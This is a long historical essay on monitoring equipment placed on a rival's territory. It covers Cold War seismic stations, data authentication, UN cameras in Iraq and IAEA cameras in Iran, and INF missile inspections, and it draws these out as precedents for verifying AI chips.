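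The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed disarmament in a private capacity, offered an apparent way out. At their London meeting in September 1962, some of the scientists proposed seismic stations that would run without staff. Khrushchev (1962) took up the idea on 28 September in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*. He still held that distant instruments were adequate, but he offered two or three such stations in the earthquake zones of each nuclear power, with more near the borders. He called this "mechanical control without men" and said his government agreed to it only for the sake of a treaty. The Soviet leadership had accepted, in principle, sealed monitoring equipment on its soil ten years before the agreements that protected satellites.

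Kennedy, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, welcomed the idea on 8 October but said that it would take far more than two or three stations, plus a modest number of inspections. By December the two governments were discussing sites. Moscow had named three places, all outside the most active earthquake areas. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that stations there would detect more events but rarely show what caused them. He asked for several near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent, and suggested placing others across the border in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three.

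Kennedy also asked that American or international observers periodically visit the stations with portable seismometers and set them on the same pedestals as the resident instruments. This was the simplest form of authentication, because if both instruments recorded the same tremors, the monitoring side would have some reason to trust the resident one.

On 16 January 1963 William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, gave Soviet diplomats an outline of what an automatic station might contain, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. Each station would have two sets of seismometers, one for rapid and one for slow vibrations, each measuring movement in three directions. It would also have a clock, a means of calibration and a recorder able to store two or three months of data. The station would transmit nothing.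 "Courier-inspectors" would collect the records every couple of months, so weeks might pass after an explosion before anyone read the trace. The outline had no provision for detecting whether the host had altered the recordings before collection.

The Soviet side then proposed three sites in the United States, and its delegate Semyon Tsarapkin said its scientists had chosen them with seismic zones in mind. One was near Augusta, South Carolina, in the same area as the Savannah River plant. Another was in the Santa Fe and Albuquerque area of New Mexico, which contained the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, and the third was in eastern Washington state, which contained the Hanford plutonium works. All of these facilities were central to the American weapons programme, and whatever the reason for the choice, the couriers would have travelled regularly to the areas around them. The Americans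 proposed different sites, mostly beside seismic stations they already ran.

### Three inspections against seven

The stations were supposed to reduce the need for inspectors. With fewer instruments near a shock, analysts locate it less precisely, and a team has to search a larger area. In 1961 the Americans had proposed searching 200 or 500 square kilometres per inspection, assuming 19 internationally staffed stations in the Soviet Union. In Foster's outline, which assumed only a few automatic stations, the area was 700 to 800 square kilometres. A host that refused equipment therefore exposed more of its territory to each visit. The team would search for radioactive debris from low-flying aircraft and on the ground, drilling if necessary, while host-country observers watched.

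Daley argues in War on the Rocks that both sides' figures were political judgments. That holds for the final gap between three inspections and seven, but the American figure began as a calculation. Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator, explained the formula in a letter of February 1963. Washington wanted to inspect one in five of the events it could not identify. That meant 12 inspections a year if Soviet scientists were right that there were no more than 60 such events, and could mean up to 20 if American scientists were right that there were more. By late 1962 better instruments had reduced the demand to between eight and ten. In January the Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko asked Foster exactly how the stations would change the quota. Foster doubted that there was an exact relationship and said political judgment came into it. According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy was privately willing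 to consider six or even five.

The Soviets published no formula for their figure, and it hardly changed. Khrushchev told Kennedy that he considered inspection unnecessary and accepted two or three a year only to reach agreement. The Americans objected that so few would be nearly useless. Foster pointed out that the monitoring side would have to save one inspection until nearly the end of each year in case something suspicious happened late, which left two for the other months.

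A misunderstanding made things worse. Khrushchev believed that Dean had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that Washington might accept two to four inspections, so he thought he was meeting an American offer. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, denied this and said he had named eight to ten. According to Dean, Kuznetsov answered that Moscow would never agree to anything like eight to ten stations or inspections, and then said that there could be no agreement. Dean was defending his own conduct, but Kennedy's December letter gives the same version.

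The two sides held ten meetings in January, first in New York and then in Washington as well. They exchanged lists of sites and measurements of background noise, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and Moscow ended the talks on 31 January. On 15 April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the remaining difference was between three inspections and seven. They called the gap on automatic stations "fairly narrow", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). They also described an impasse over procedure, with Moscow wanting to settle the number of inspections before the rules for them and the West wanting the rules first.

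The Soviet Union therefore found visiting inspectors harder to accept than sealed equipment, and the equipment was not what defeated the complete ban of 1963. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the scientists who favoured inspection were trying to introduce spies. In his memoirs he gave a reason that fits Vaynman's argument: inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The treaty the three governments signed in Moscow on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could rely on its own sensors, and underground testing became routine.

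### A box that both sides can trust

The automatic stations of 1963 existed only as a list of parts. If one had gone into service, the Soviet Union would have held the evidence against itself for months at a time. It could have opened the recorder and replaced a suspicious trace with one from a quiet day. The Soviet government, in turn, would have had only American assurances about what was inside an American instrument on its territory.

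Engineers at Sandia, the US laboratory that builds the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, spent years on this problem. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician there, described their solution in a series of papers that included *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. He assumed that the host and the monitor distrust each other and are both willing to cheat. Both must still be able to trust the same data system, which shows the monitor, and perhaps outsiders, whether the host has broken the treaty.

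The physical safeguard is a tamper-evident housing. The sensors and electronics sit in a sealed container, ideally at the bottom of a borehole, with seals or wiring that cannot be cut and restored without leaving a trace. Sandia's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*, a brochure on the laboratory's work, advertised enclosures of this kind for monitoring disused chemical weapon sites. A housing can't keep out a determined government that owns the ground around it, but it can ensure that the monitoring side finds out about a break-in. If the electronics hold a secret key, the container can erase it as soon as somebody breaks in, so whatever the box sends afterwards will fail the next check.

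That check protects the data on their way out. The box sends its data unencrypted, so the host can read every measurement, and attaches a short code calculated from the data and the box's secret key. If somebody changes one number in the record, the code no longer matches. Encrypting everything would also expose tampering, but no government wants a foreign box on its soil sending messages the government can't read.

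If the box and the monitoring side share a single secret key, two problems remain. The host can't check the code attached to each message, because that requires the key. And anyone who can check a code can also make one, so the monitoring side could invent a record of a test that never took place. Public-key cryptography largely solves the first problem. The box signs each message with a private key, and anyone, including the host, can check the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to forge one.

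Whoever creates the private key might keep a copy, so a host caught cheating could claim that the monitoring side had forged the evidence. Simmons's solution was to chain together separate authentication channels belonging to the different parties, so that an undetectable forgery would require all of the parties to act together. Everyone can still read all the data, and an outside arbiter can be persuaded that a record is genuine even if one party later denies it.

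Simmons said explicitly that his solution dealt only with manipulation of the data and assumed a sound measuring system. A valid signature shows that a record came from the box unaltered, but not that the box is in a quiet place. A host could run heavy machinery nearby and drown a small explosion in noise without touching the equipment, so Kennedy's visitors with portable seismometers would still have been useful. An authentication scheme could also carry hidden information, so a careful host would want to examine it as well as the sensors.

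### The National Seismic Stations

Jimmy Carter reopened negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban in 1977, with Britain as the third party. The talks came closer than any others in the Cold War to an agreement on sealed stations. The Soviet Union accepted unattended, tamper-resistant stations on its territory, called National Seismic Stations, and the negotiators settled on ten each for the Soviet Union and the United States. In 1962, Kuznetsov had told Dean that such a number was out of the question.

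The number then became a problem for Britain. Moscow wanted ten stations there too, for the sake of equal treatment, and London offered one. Ten stations would have added little information, since Britain was a small country with no test site of its own and conducted its tests in Nevada. The Soviet demand made more sense as a matter of status, because a country that hosts foreign equipment while its negotiating partner does not has accepted a lower position.

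The delegations also disagreed about who would supply the equipment. If the monitoring side builds the station, it can be confident of the seals and the signing key, but the host has to examine a foreign machine for hidden functions. If the host builds the station, it knows what is inside, but the monitoring side has to establish that nobody has built in a way to falsify the record. Signing the data narrows the problem to the part that does the signing, which someone still has to make. The talks lapsed at the end of 1980 with these questions open, and the Reagan administration did not resume them.

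### American instruments near Semipalatinsk

Private scientists broke the deadlock in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up a few high-quality seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Americans worked on the stations with colleagues from the Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow.

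Three stations surrounded the site. The scientists fired three large chemical explosions to test the stations' sensitivity, see how well high-frequency waves travelled through the local rock, and compare chemical blasts with nuclear ones and with earthquakes. One ten-tonne charge, a hundredth of a kiloton, showed up clearly 255 kilometres away, although waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at the same moment. Because the scientists knew the exact size of each charge, they could also calibrate the area, which helps anyone later estimate the size of a nuclear test there from a distance.

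The Office of Technology Assessment was cautious about these results. It accepted that high-frequency data were useful, but seismologists disagreed about whether recordings from one region could predict how well a network would perform across the whole Soviet Union. The arrangement was also much easier than the one the diplomats had attempted, because scientists from both countries could stand beside the instruments instead of trusting a sealed box, and neither government depended on the data to verify a treaty. The stations mattered mainly for political reasons, since American equipment was recording with official permission beside one of the most secret places in the Soviet Union.

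### The Joint Verification Experiment

The governments followed two years later, but their concern was the size of tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and a companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Tests of that size were easy to detect but hard to measure from a distance, because the same bomb shakes distant instruments more or less strongly depending on the rock around it. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, and the Reagan administration wanted to measure the explosions at the test site.

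Its preferred method was called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled close to the bomb's hole. Equipment on the surface sends pulses down the cable, and they reflect from its lower end. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, so the echoes return progressively sooner. The rate at which the cable shortens gives the speed of the shock wave through the rock, which in turn gives the size of the explosion.

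In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side tried out such measurements at the other's test site, first in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and then at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Teams from the rival country drilled, laid cables and set up recorders a short distance from a live nuclear device. This was far more intrusive than a seismic station, and a cable that close can also pick up electrical signals that reveal something about the bomb's design. The verification protocols that followed allowed the host to install equipment that blocked these signals. Specialists in warhead inspection have since done much more work on how to verify without revealing a weapon's design.

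Van der Vink and Paine report that after the experiment, the Bush administration sent the two treaties to the Senate with extensive new protocols, and said it would need an undefined period of implementation before considering any further restriction on testing. The protocols made it possible to verify a limit that both countries already said they were observing, but they did not bring the complete ban closer, and the administration used their implementation as a reason to delay it.

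### A network that belongs to its hosts

The complete ban came in 1996 with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its International Monitoring System, the 300-station network in Baker's comparison, detects signals underground, in the oceans and in the air. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1987) traced the idea of a uniform worldwide network with international data exchange to the experts of 1958.

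The seismic part has a primary and an auxiliary network. Some stations have one instrument that measures movement in three directions, and others are arrays of instruments (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012). According to the National Science Foundation's *Global Neighborhood Watch* (1996), the system took in stations from a global network that American research institutions were already installing to study earthquakes.

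The treaty settled the old dispute over who should supply the stations by having each host state own and operate those on its territory, to common technical standards. The data go to a centre in Vienna that serves all the members. Certification is much easier under this arrangement because the host is examining its own equipment, but authentication is more important because the station's owner may be the state under suspicion.

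In a May 1996 Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended signing the data at all critical monitoring stations. He preferred public-key methods for a treaty with many members. A single secret key would be useless there, since every state able to check the data could also forge them. With public keys, any member can verify that a record from Russia or the United States is the one the station produced.

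The number of stations gives the members another safeguard. Instruments in many countries record a large explosion, so neighbours' records would contradict any data a government falsified, and a station that stopped transmitting at a suspicious moment would draw attention. A bilateral arrangement lacks this check from other countries. The protection is weakest for the smallest explosions, because only the nearest stations detect them, and those may all belong to the state that is testing.

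The dispute over inspections ended in a compromise that the negotiators of 1963 had not considered. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty sets no annual quota, but a state that wants an inspection must win the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. Inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force, which Baker notes it is not on course to do, so for now the monitoring stations operate without them.

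### What acceptance depended on

Cold War engineers and diplomats therefore did face the problem of monitors on a rival's premises, contrary to the claim that they never had to. They worked on it for decades and made a lot of technical progress. Such monitoring was accepted in principle in 1962, only four years after the experts' report of 1958, but no American seismometer ran beside a Soviet test site until 1986.

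Technology explains only part of the delay. The stations of 1986 did not rely on Simmons's signatures, and seismologists could have installed cruder versions in 1963. The larger change was in Moscow, where Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and halted Soviet testing for a time. He wanted a ban and had less to fear than Khrushchev from foreigners who might see how weak the country was. Signed data became essential later, when the stations had to serve a treaty among states that did not trust one another.

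Reciprocity mattered throughout. The Soviet side demanded stations in the United States whenever it offered them at home, and then demanded them in Britain too. The type of instrument also mattered, because a seismometer, like a satellite's camera, could not disable a weapon. The negotiators therefore had to weigh only the risks of espionage and false accusations.

Even with that advantage, no sealed station in the strict sense, designed by one superpower and left unattended on the other's soil, ever went into service in the Soviet Union. Scientists from both countries ran the 1986 stations together, the 1988 teams took their cables with them when they left, and the 1996 network belongs to the countries that host it.

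## United Nations monitoring equipment in Iraq and Iran

The sealed seismic stations planned for the Soviet Union did not go into service, but in the 1990s the United Nations ran cameras, air samplers and radio relays in Iraq between inspectors' visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, has used similar equipment in Iran. Iraq and Iran both accused the monitors of serving their enemies. American officials confirmed part of Iraq's charge and described a worse operation to a reporter on condition of anonymity. Iran's charge that the Agency's cameras had helped saboteurs remains an allegation, and the Agency rejects it.

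### Cameras that Iraq did not want

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and every missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy the weapons and then make sure Iraq did not rebuild them. Inspection visits alone could not ensure this, because much of the machinery had lawful uses. For example, Iraq was allowed to build short-range missiles, and the same machines could make parts for longer-range ones.

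Iraq was a defeated country under an oil embargo, so it was much less able to refuse than the Soviet Union had been in 1963, but it still resisted. In the summer of 1993 the Commission wanted cameras at two stands where Iraq tested rocket engines. Iraq objected that this would amount to long-term monitoring under a resolution it had not accepted, and it kept refusing even after the Security Council demanded that it comply. For some weeks the cameras were installed but switched off, while Iraq announced each rocket test in advance so that the Commission could send an observer. The Commission activated the cameras on 25 September. According to UNSCOM's *Sixth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993), Iraq's main worries about monitoring were the safety of its leaders, its sovereignty and its economic and technical development.

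The first cameras for the United Nations came from Livermore, a weapons laboratory in the United States, Iraq's chief enemy. *The development of a monitoring system for use in Iraq* (1996), a Livermore paper, recounts that the Commission asked for them through the US State Department in April 1993 and that the laboratory delivered two video systems within two weeks. The plan was to watch the pictures from the Sheraton Hotel in Baghdad. A second design, in service from June 1994, extended the system to 25 facilities. The paper acknowledges that the hurry kept the engineers from considering a wide range of foreign suppliers.

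By October 1995 the Commission had more than 40 cameras at 16 missile facilities, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). Staff collected the videotapes at least every 30 days. They also fixed tamper-proof tags to more than 120 pieces of missile equipment so that inspectors could tell whether a machine had been moved or replaced. At six chemical plants they installed 19 air samplers to collect traces of whatever the plants released. In spring 1996 the Commission added a chain of radio relays, called repeater stations, that passed the camera signals on to Baghdad, where inspectors could watch important sites live (UNSCOM, 1996).

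The system caught violations. In April 1995 the Commission ordered Iraq to destroy five key pieces of equipment it had bought for banned missiles, and to stop using them in the meantime. Iraqi engineers kept some of the machinery running to make parts for their current missiles, and the cameras recorded it. Iraq gave in, and the equipment was destroyed by the end of July.

Interference also began quickly. During a confrontation in November 1997, the Commission reported that Iraq had moved equipment out of the cameras' view and that the cameras had been tampered with. Later that month, inspectors found cut power cables at one site, which Iraqi officials blamed on a psychopath, according to UNSCOM (1998). Follow-up inspections found no direct evidence that Iraq had used the missing equipment for weapons, so the cameras had shown only a breach of the monitoring rules. *Lessons from UNSCOM and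 IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling* (1996), a paper from Sandia, had already warned that such systems cannot replace trained inspectors on site.

### Two eavesdropping operations

In early 1999 the American press reported that US intelligence had used the Commission to spy on Iraq. The reports concerned two separate operations, and the evidence for them differs.

The Commission knew about the first. Elite Iraqi security units, which also protected Saddam Hussein, moved forbidden material and documents out of the inspectors' way. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch 1999), in the Boston Globe, reported that the Commission accepted American help, including commercial radio scanners, to overhear these units. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages and said the Commission had asked for it, according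 to *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* in Arms Control Today. The United States gave the intercepts relevant to disarmament to the Commission's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for this, because the same people guarded the weapons and the president.

Who controlled the operation is disputed. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in August 1998, told Lynch that the United States took it over that spring and stopped sharing the results. Butler called the charge completely false. Lynch also noted that in December 1998 American and British bombers struck several of the organisations under surveillance, although it was unclear whether the intercepts had helped choose the targets. Even by the American account, an inspection body had given a hostile power information about the protection of Iraq's head of state.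 In 1993, Iraq had listed the safety of its leaders among its concerns.

The second operation would be far more damaging to the case for monitoring equipment, but the evidence for it is weaker. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post of 2 March that the technicians who built the repeater stations were American intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden extra antennas in the stations. Iraqi commanders spoke to their infantry and armoured forces over microwave links, which send a narrow beam between hilltop towers. Aircraft and satellites have difficulty intercepting such a beam, but a receiver on the ground near its path can do so. The technicians placed some of the relays close to important junctions in the Iraqi network. The equipment supposedly carried the Commission's pictures to Baghdad while also collecting ordinary military traffic unrelated to forbidden weapons.

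According to Gellman's sources, Washington deliberately told neither Butler nor his predecessor, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus. American officials did not want their access to depend on an international body that might stop operating. They said they had considered the risk of discrediting arms control inspections, but decided to go ahead because they judged the stakes in Iraq to be high and discovery unlikely.

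Gellman's detailed account drew on US government employees and on documents describing the classified operation. He reported that the Commission's director of operations had clashed repeatedly with the chief engineer, who told him little. Some Commission technical staff had noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission when American U-2 aircraft flew overhead. In January a senior American official had told reporters that Washington put no agents on the UN teams. In March, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat that denial, and the State Department would neither confirm nor deny the spying. But Gellman's sources were anonymous, and his article doesn't cite anyone who examined a relay station and found an antenna.

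Ekeus did not believe the story. "I think it can't be true," he told Gellman, because the stations stood in the open in Iraqi hands and Iraqi counterintelligence agents were taking them apart all the time. Iraq's own account, *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*, complains that UN immunity prevented its officials from opening the Commission's equipment cases. This is compatible with Ekeus's statement, since the complaint concerns sealed cases on arrival and he was describing equipment already in the field. If Gellman was right, a suspicious government with skilled technicians and physical access missed the antennas, perhaps because a radio relay is expected to contain antennas. That should worry anyone who expects a host to certify a computer chip, which is much harder to take apart and understand.

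Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that Butler, Ekeus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing of such an operation. Butler told associates that if it was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". The Commission operated the equipment, but its own checks would not have protected it. The authentication methods Simmons describes would have shown that the pictures reaching Baghdad were genuine, as they presumably were, but would not have revealed a second receiver in the same housing. The Commission relied on governments to lend it the equipment and the people to maintain it, so it had little independent means of finding out what else the equipment did.

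### How the monitoring in Iraq ended

Monitoring had stopped before newspapers printed the spying reports, though the reports are sometimes blamed for ending the inspections. Iraq had been alleging spying for years. On 29 October 1997 it announced that no Americans could take part in the Commission's work, and a few days later it called the Commission's U-2, supplied by the United States, a spy plane. The Commission would not accept a ban by nationality, and monitoring inspections stopped until 22 November. An accusation without public proof had halted inspections for more than three weeks, during which the equipment disappeared from the cameras' view.

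Iraq also wanted the sanctions lifted, and on 5 August 1998 it suspended cooperation with the Commission and demanded that the Security Council take the first step towards ending them. It promised to let monitoring continue but blocked visits to some sites, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998). On 31 October it banned monitoring too. In December the Commission withdrew its staff immediately before American and British air strikes, and it never used the camera system again.

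The reports did affect what came next. Arms Control Today wrote that they might have fatally undermined the Commission's credibility, and Russia was calling for its abolition. A UN review panel recommended monitoring that was, if anything, more intrusive, but it wanted the inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the Commission with UNMOVIC, which hired its staff on UN contracts. Almost all of the Commission's staff had been on loan from national governments, which paid them. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concluded that an inspection agency has to be independent and be seen to be independent.

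The better-designed agency waited almost three years to enter Iraq. By August 2000, during that wait, the CIA was reporting that Iraq had dismantled the video system and that its weapons programmes were hard to assess without access on the ground, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000). The agency's inspectors worked in Iraq only from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003, according to The Trench.

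### How the Agency's cameras and seals work

The International Atomic Energy Agency's equipment is part of an older and more routine system. Agency inspectors measure a state's nuclear material during visits. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved or opened anything, so inspectors don't have to measure it all again. The Agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

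A seal, like the housing of a sealed seismic station, only shows that somebody has been inside. The traditional seal is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire threaded through a container lid or cabinet door. Before an inspector takes the cap to a plant, technicians record the random marks on its inner surface. Anyone opening the container has to cut the wire or break the cap, and technicians would notice the different marks on a substitute cap when the inspector brought it back to Vienna. Other seals use a loop of optical fibre. In the electronic version, light passes through the loop, and the seal records the time whenever somebody opens it.

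The cameras sit in sealed housings with backup batteries and take pictures at set intervals. Newer models sign each picture digitally, which protects it much as the signatures Simmons proposed would protect seismic data. A host can still cover the lens, turn off the lights or smash the camera. This leaves a gap in the Agency's record, but the Agency usually knows roughly when the gap began and can ask for an explanation.

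Inspectors normally collect the recordings on their visits, and some installations send data to the Agency directly. In February 2021, Iran stopped the additional monitoring it had accepted under its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers. The cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the agreement was restored. Under this kind of escrow, the Agency might later be able to fill in the missing months, but only if Iran preserved the recordings.

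### The Karaj workshop

On 23 June 2021, sabotage damaged a workshop in Karaj, west of Tehran, that made parts for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it for reactor fuel or weapons. Iran blamed Israel and removed the Agency's four cameras, saying the attack had destroyed one. It did not let the Agency examine them until 4 September, when inspectors found that the destroyed camera's data storage unit was missing, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Inspectors tried to install new cameras once in September and twice in October, but Iran turned them away each time, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*.

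Iran suggested that the Agency might have had a part in the attack. Tollast (2021) reported in November, in *UN 'categorically rejects' Iranian claim it helped sabotage nuclear site*, that the Agency categorically denied this. By then the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, was warning that it was close to being unable to maintain continuity of knowledge.

The dispute over the missing unit counts against the idea that the camera had been sending live pictures to anyone through its normal functions. It stored its images on board, and if the Agency had held another copy, it would not have needed to ask Iran where the unit was. Only an examination of the hardware could address the suspicion of a hidden transmitter, and it would not address concerns about what the inspectors themselves knew. The Jerusalem Post quotes Grossi's assurance that his inspectors were very familiar with Karaj,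 its equipment and its production lines. He meant that they could work out what had happened while the cameras were down, but a security officer in Tehran might have thought that the same knowledge would be useful to a saboteur, and inspectors would still have it after they left.

Iran and the Agency reached an agreement on 15 December, and the Agency announced that it would install replacement cameras within days. IAEA (2021) contains no details of the inspection Iran obtained in return. According to PIR Center's *IAEA, Iranian Nuclear Facilities And Missing Videos* (2021), the Agency would give Iran a sample camera, which Iranian security and judicial experts would examine while the Agency's experts watched. On 17 December Grossi showed reporters in Vienna a camera of the type used at Karaj. Two days later Iran said that its technical inspection had begun, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran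 says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021).

This was a sensible, if partial, answer to the conflict between certification and authentication. Iranian specialists could search a camera for hidden functions but could not secretly alter it, because Agency staff were present. However, the result applies to the other cameras only if they are identical to the sample. Iran would have had stronger assurance if it could have chosen the sample at random from the cameras about to be installed.

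The agreement left the recordings where they were, and The Iran Primer's *Iran and IAEA Reach Compromise on Karaj* called it only a partial solution because the Agency still could not see what its cameras recorded. The missing memory also remained unexplained. Grossi told reporters he doubted it had simply vanished in the attack. Iran's atomic energy organisation answered that the sabotage had destroyed the records and that the Agency should make sure its members did not become targets of such attacks, according to a German Press Agency report carried by Daily Sabah (2021). Neither side proved its version. Iran's suspicion had nonetheless kept cameras out of the workshop for nearly six months, and the Agency could not have disproved it by testing its own equipment, because Iran would have had to trust the test.

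### When the host takes the equipment down

In June 2022 Iran removed monitoring equipment on a much larger scale, and this time it did not claim that the cameras were dangerous. The Agency's board of governors had censured Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran then took down 27 cameras, essentially the ones it had accepted under the 2015 agreement, and left about 40 others that its basic obligations required. Grossi announced the removal the next day and warned that unless monitoring was restored within three or four weeks, the gap would deal what he called a fatal blow to the 2015 agreement. Iran later let only a few cameras back in, and the Agency could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuge parts the country had made.

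The break in 2025 was more severe. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iranian officials accused Grossi of helping to justify the attacks with a critical report. On 2 July a new law suspended cooperation with the Agency, and its remaining inspectors left the country two days later. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites, but Iran ended the agreement in November, after the return of UN sanctions and another critical vote by the Agency's board. By then the Agency had been unable for five months to check about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further.

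In each of these cases everyone knew at once that monitoring had stopped. A host cannot quietly remove a camera that inspectors expect to find, so even a removable device has some value as an alarm. Governments may hesitate to set it off because other states are likely to assume the worst. But the alarm does not show what the host is doing or why. Inspectors lost their view in the same way when Iran took down cameras in 2021 after an attack and in 2022 to retaliate for a diplomatic rebuke.

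Iraq shows the harm that can follow when governments misread an absence of monitoring. UNMOVIC later concluded that monitoring had deterred Iraq from resuming its forbidden programmes, and that Iraq returned to forbidden missile work only in the years without inspectors, from 1999 to 2002. That supports the suspicion that a state which removes its monitors has something to hide. But Iraq had not rebuilt the chemical and biological arsenal that the United States cited as a reason to invade in 2003, and without monitoring it had no convincing way to show this.

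Satellites kept working throughout, since neither Iraq nor Iran could remove them. After the 2025 strikes, the Agency used satellite pictures to track vehicles and construction around the bombed Iranian sites, but it could not tell from the pictures whether the uranium was still inside.

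## Measuring warheads with devices both sides must trust

The cameras and seals in Iraq and Iran recorded what happened around a machine or a container. A treaty that limits warheads may require inspectors to measure the warhead itself, and almost any useful measurement would reveal part of its design. From the late 1980s, specialists in several countries tried to build an electronic instrument that could be placed beside a warhead, report one agreed fact about it accurately and reveal nothing else. Their work is the closest technical precedent for placing electronics beside a rival's AI chips. They built several working prototypes, but no treaty is known to have adopted one.

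### Inspectors at the factory gate

The superpowers learned to measure missiles before they measured warheads. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union wanted to keep assembling the SS-25, a permitted longer-range missile, at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. In its canister, the SS-25 looked much like the banned SS-20. The two had similar first stages, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres.

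The treaty therefore let each country keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories, around the clock, for up to 13 years. They could watch the gates and patrol the fence but could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history of the American inspection agency. On 2 July 1988, American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The United States was not making a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Magna post existed mainly for reciprocity.

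Soviet negotiators had proposed devices to weigh, measure and image the railcars leaving Votkinsk. The Americans could also have eight canisters a year opened. For the imaging they brought a large X-ray machine, CargoScan. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, then the equipment and the operating procedures. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum authorising the equipment, but in late February 1990 Soviet officials objected to the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the X-ray safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), their underlying worry was that the machine would photograph more of the missile than was needed to establish its dimensions. Tape would make this worse, because analysts in the United States could study the image long after the inspection.

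On 1 March 1990 a railcar came out of the plant carrying a missile, and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused, so the railcar sat in a building inside the American compound, under constant observation, for more than a week. On the evening of 9 March, Soviet officials took it away unscanned. They opened the canister when the Americans asked, but two more missiles left the plant with only an external inspection. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical and operating changes. The scanner was working by the end of March, and according to the Federation of American Scientists history, the changes did not reduce its agreed capability.

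The governments had agreed on the machine's purpose long before this dispute, but not on exactly what it would record or who could keep the recording. While they argued, the inspectors could still measure the railcars and ask to see inside a few canisters, so the treaty did not depend on a single device.

### Neutron counts that both sides could see

A similar problem arose at bases where the Soviet Union was replacing the SS-20 with the SS-25, because a canister in the field might still hide a banned SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, and three warheads emit a different pattern of neutrons than one does.

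In the summer of 1989 an American team measured one base of each kind to obtain benchmarks. Inspectors at a converted base later set up their detectors outside each canister and compared the readings with the benchmarks. The missile passed if the figures differed by no more than 50 percent; otherwise, the Soviet crew had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened.

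Two hostile states used radiation detectors beside each other's nuclear missiles under a treaty in force. Both sides recorded and processed the data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. They needed no barrier between the inspectors and the raw data, presumably because a rough neutron count reveals little about how a warhead works.

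### How an information barrier works

A treaty that limited stored warheads, or required states to dismantle them, would need much more exact measurements, because a state could present a dummy in a sealed container. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detailed spectrum, the count of rays at each energy, depends on the material's mix of isotopes, mass and shape. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, point out that inspectors could use such measurements to reverse-engineer the weapon.

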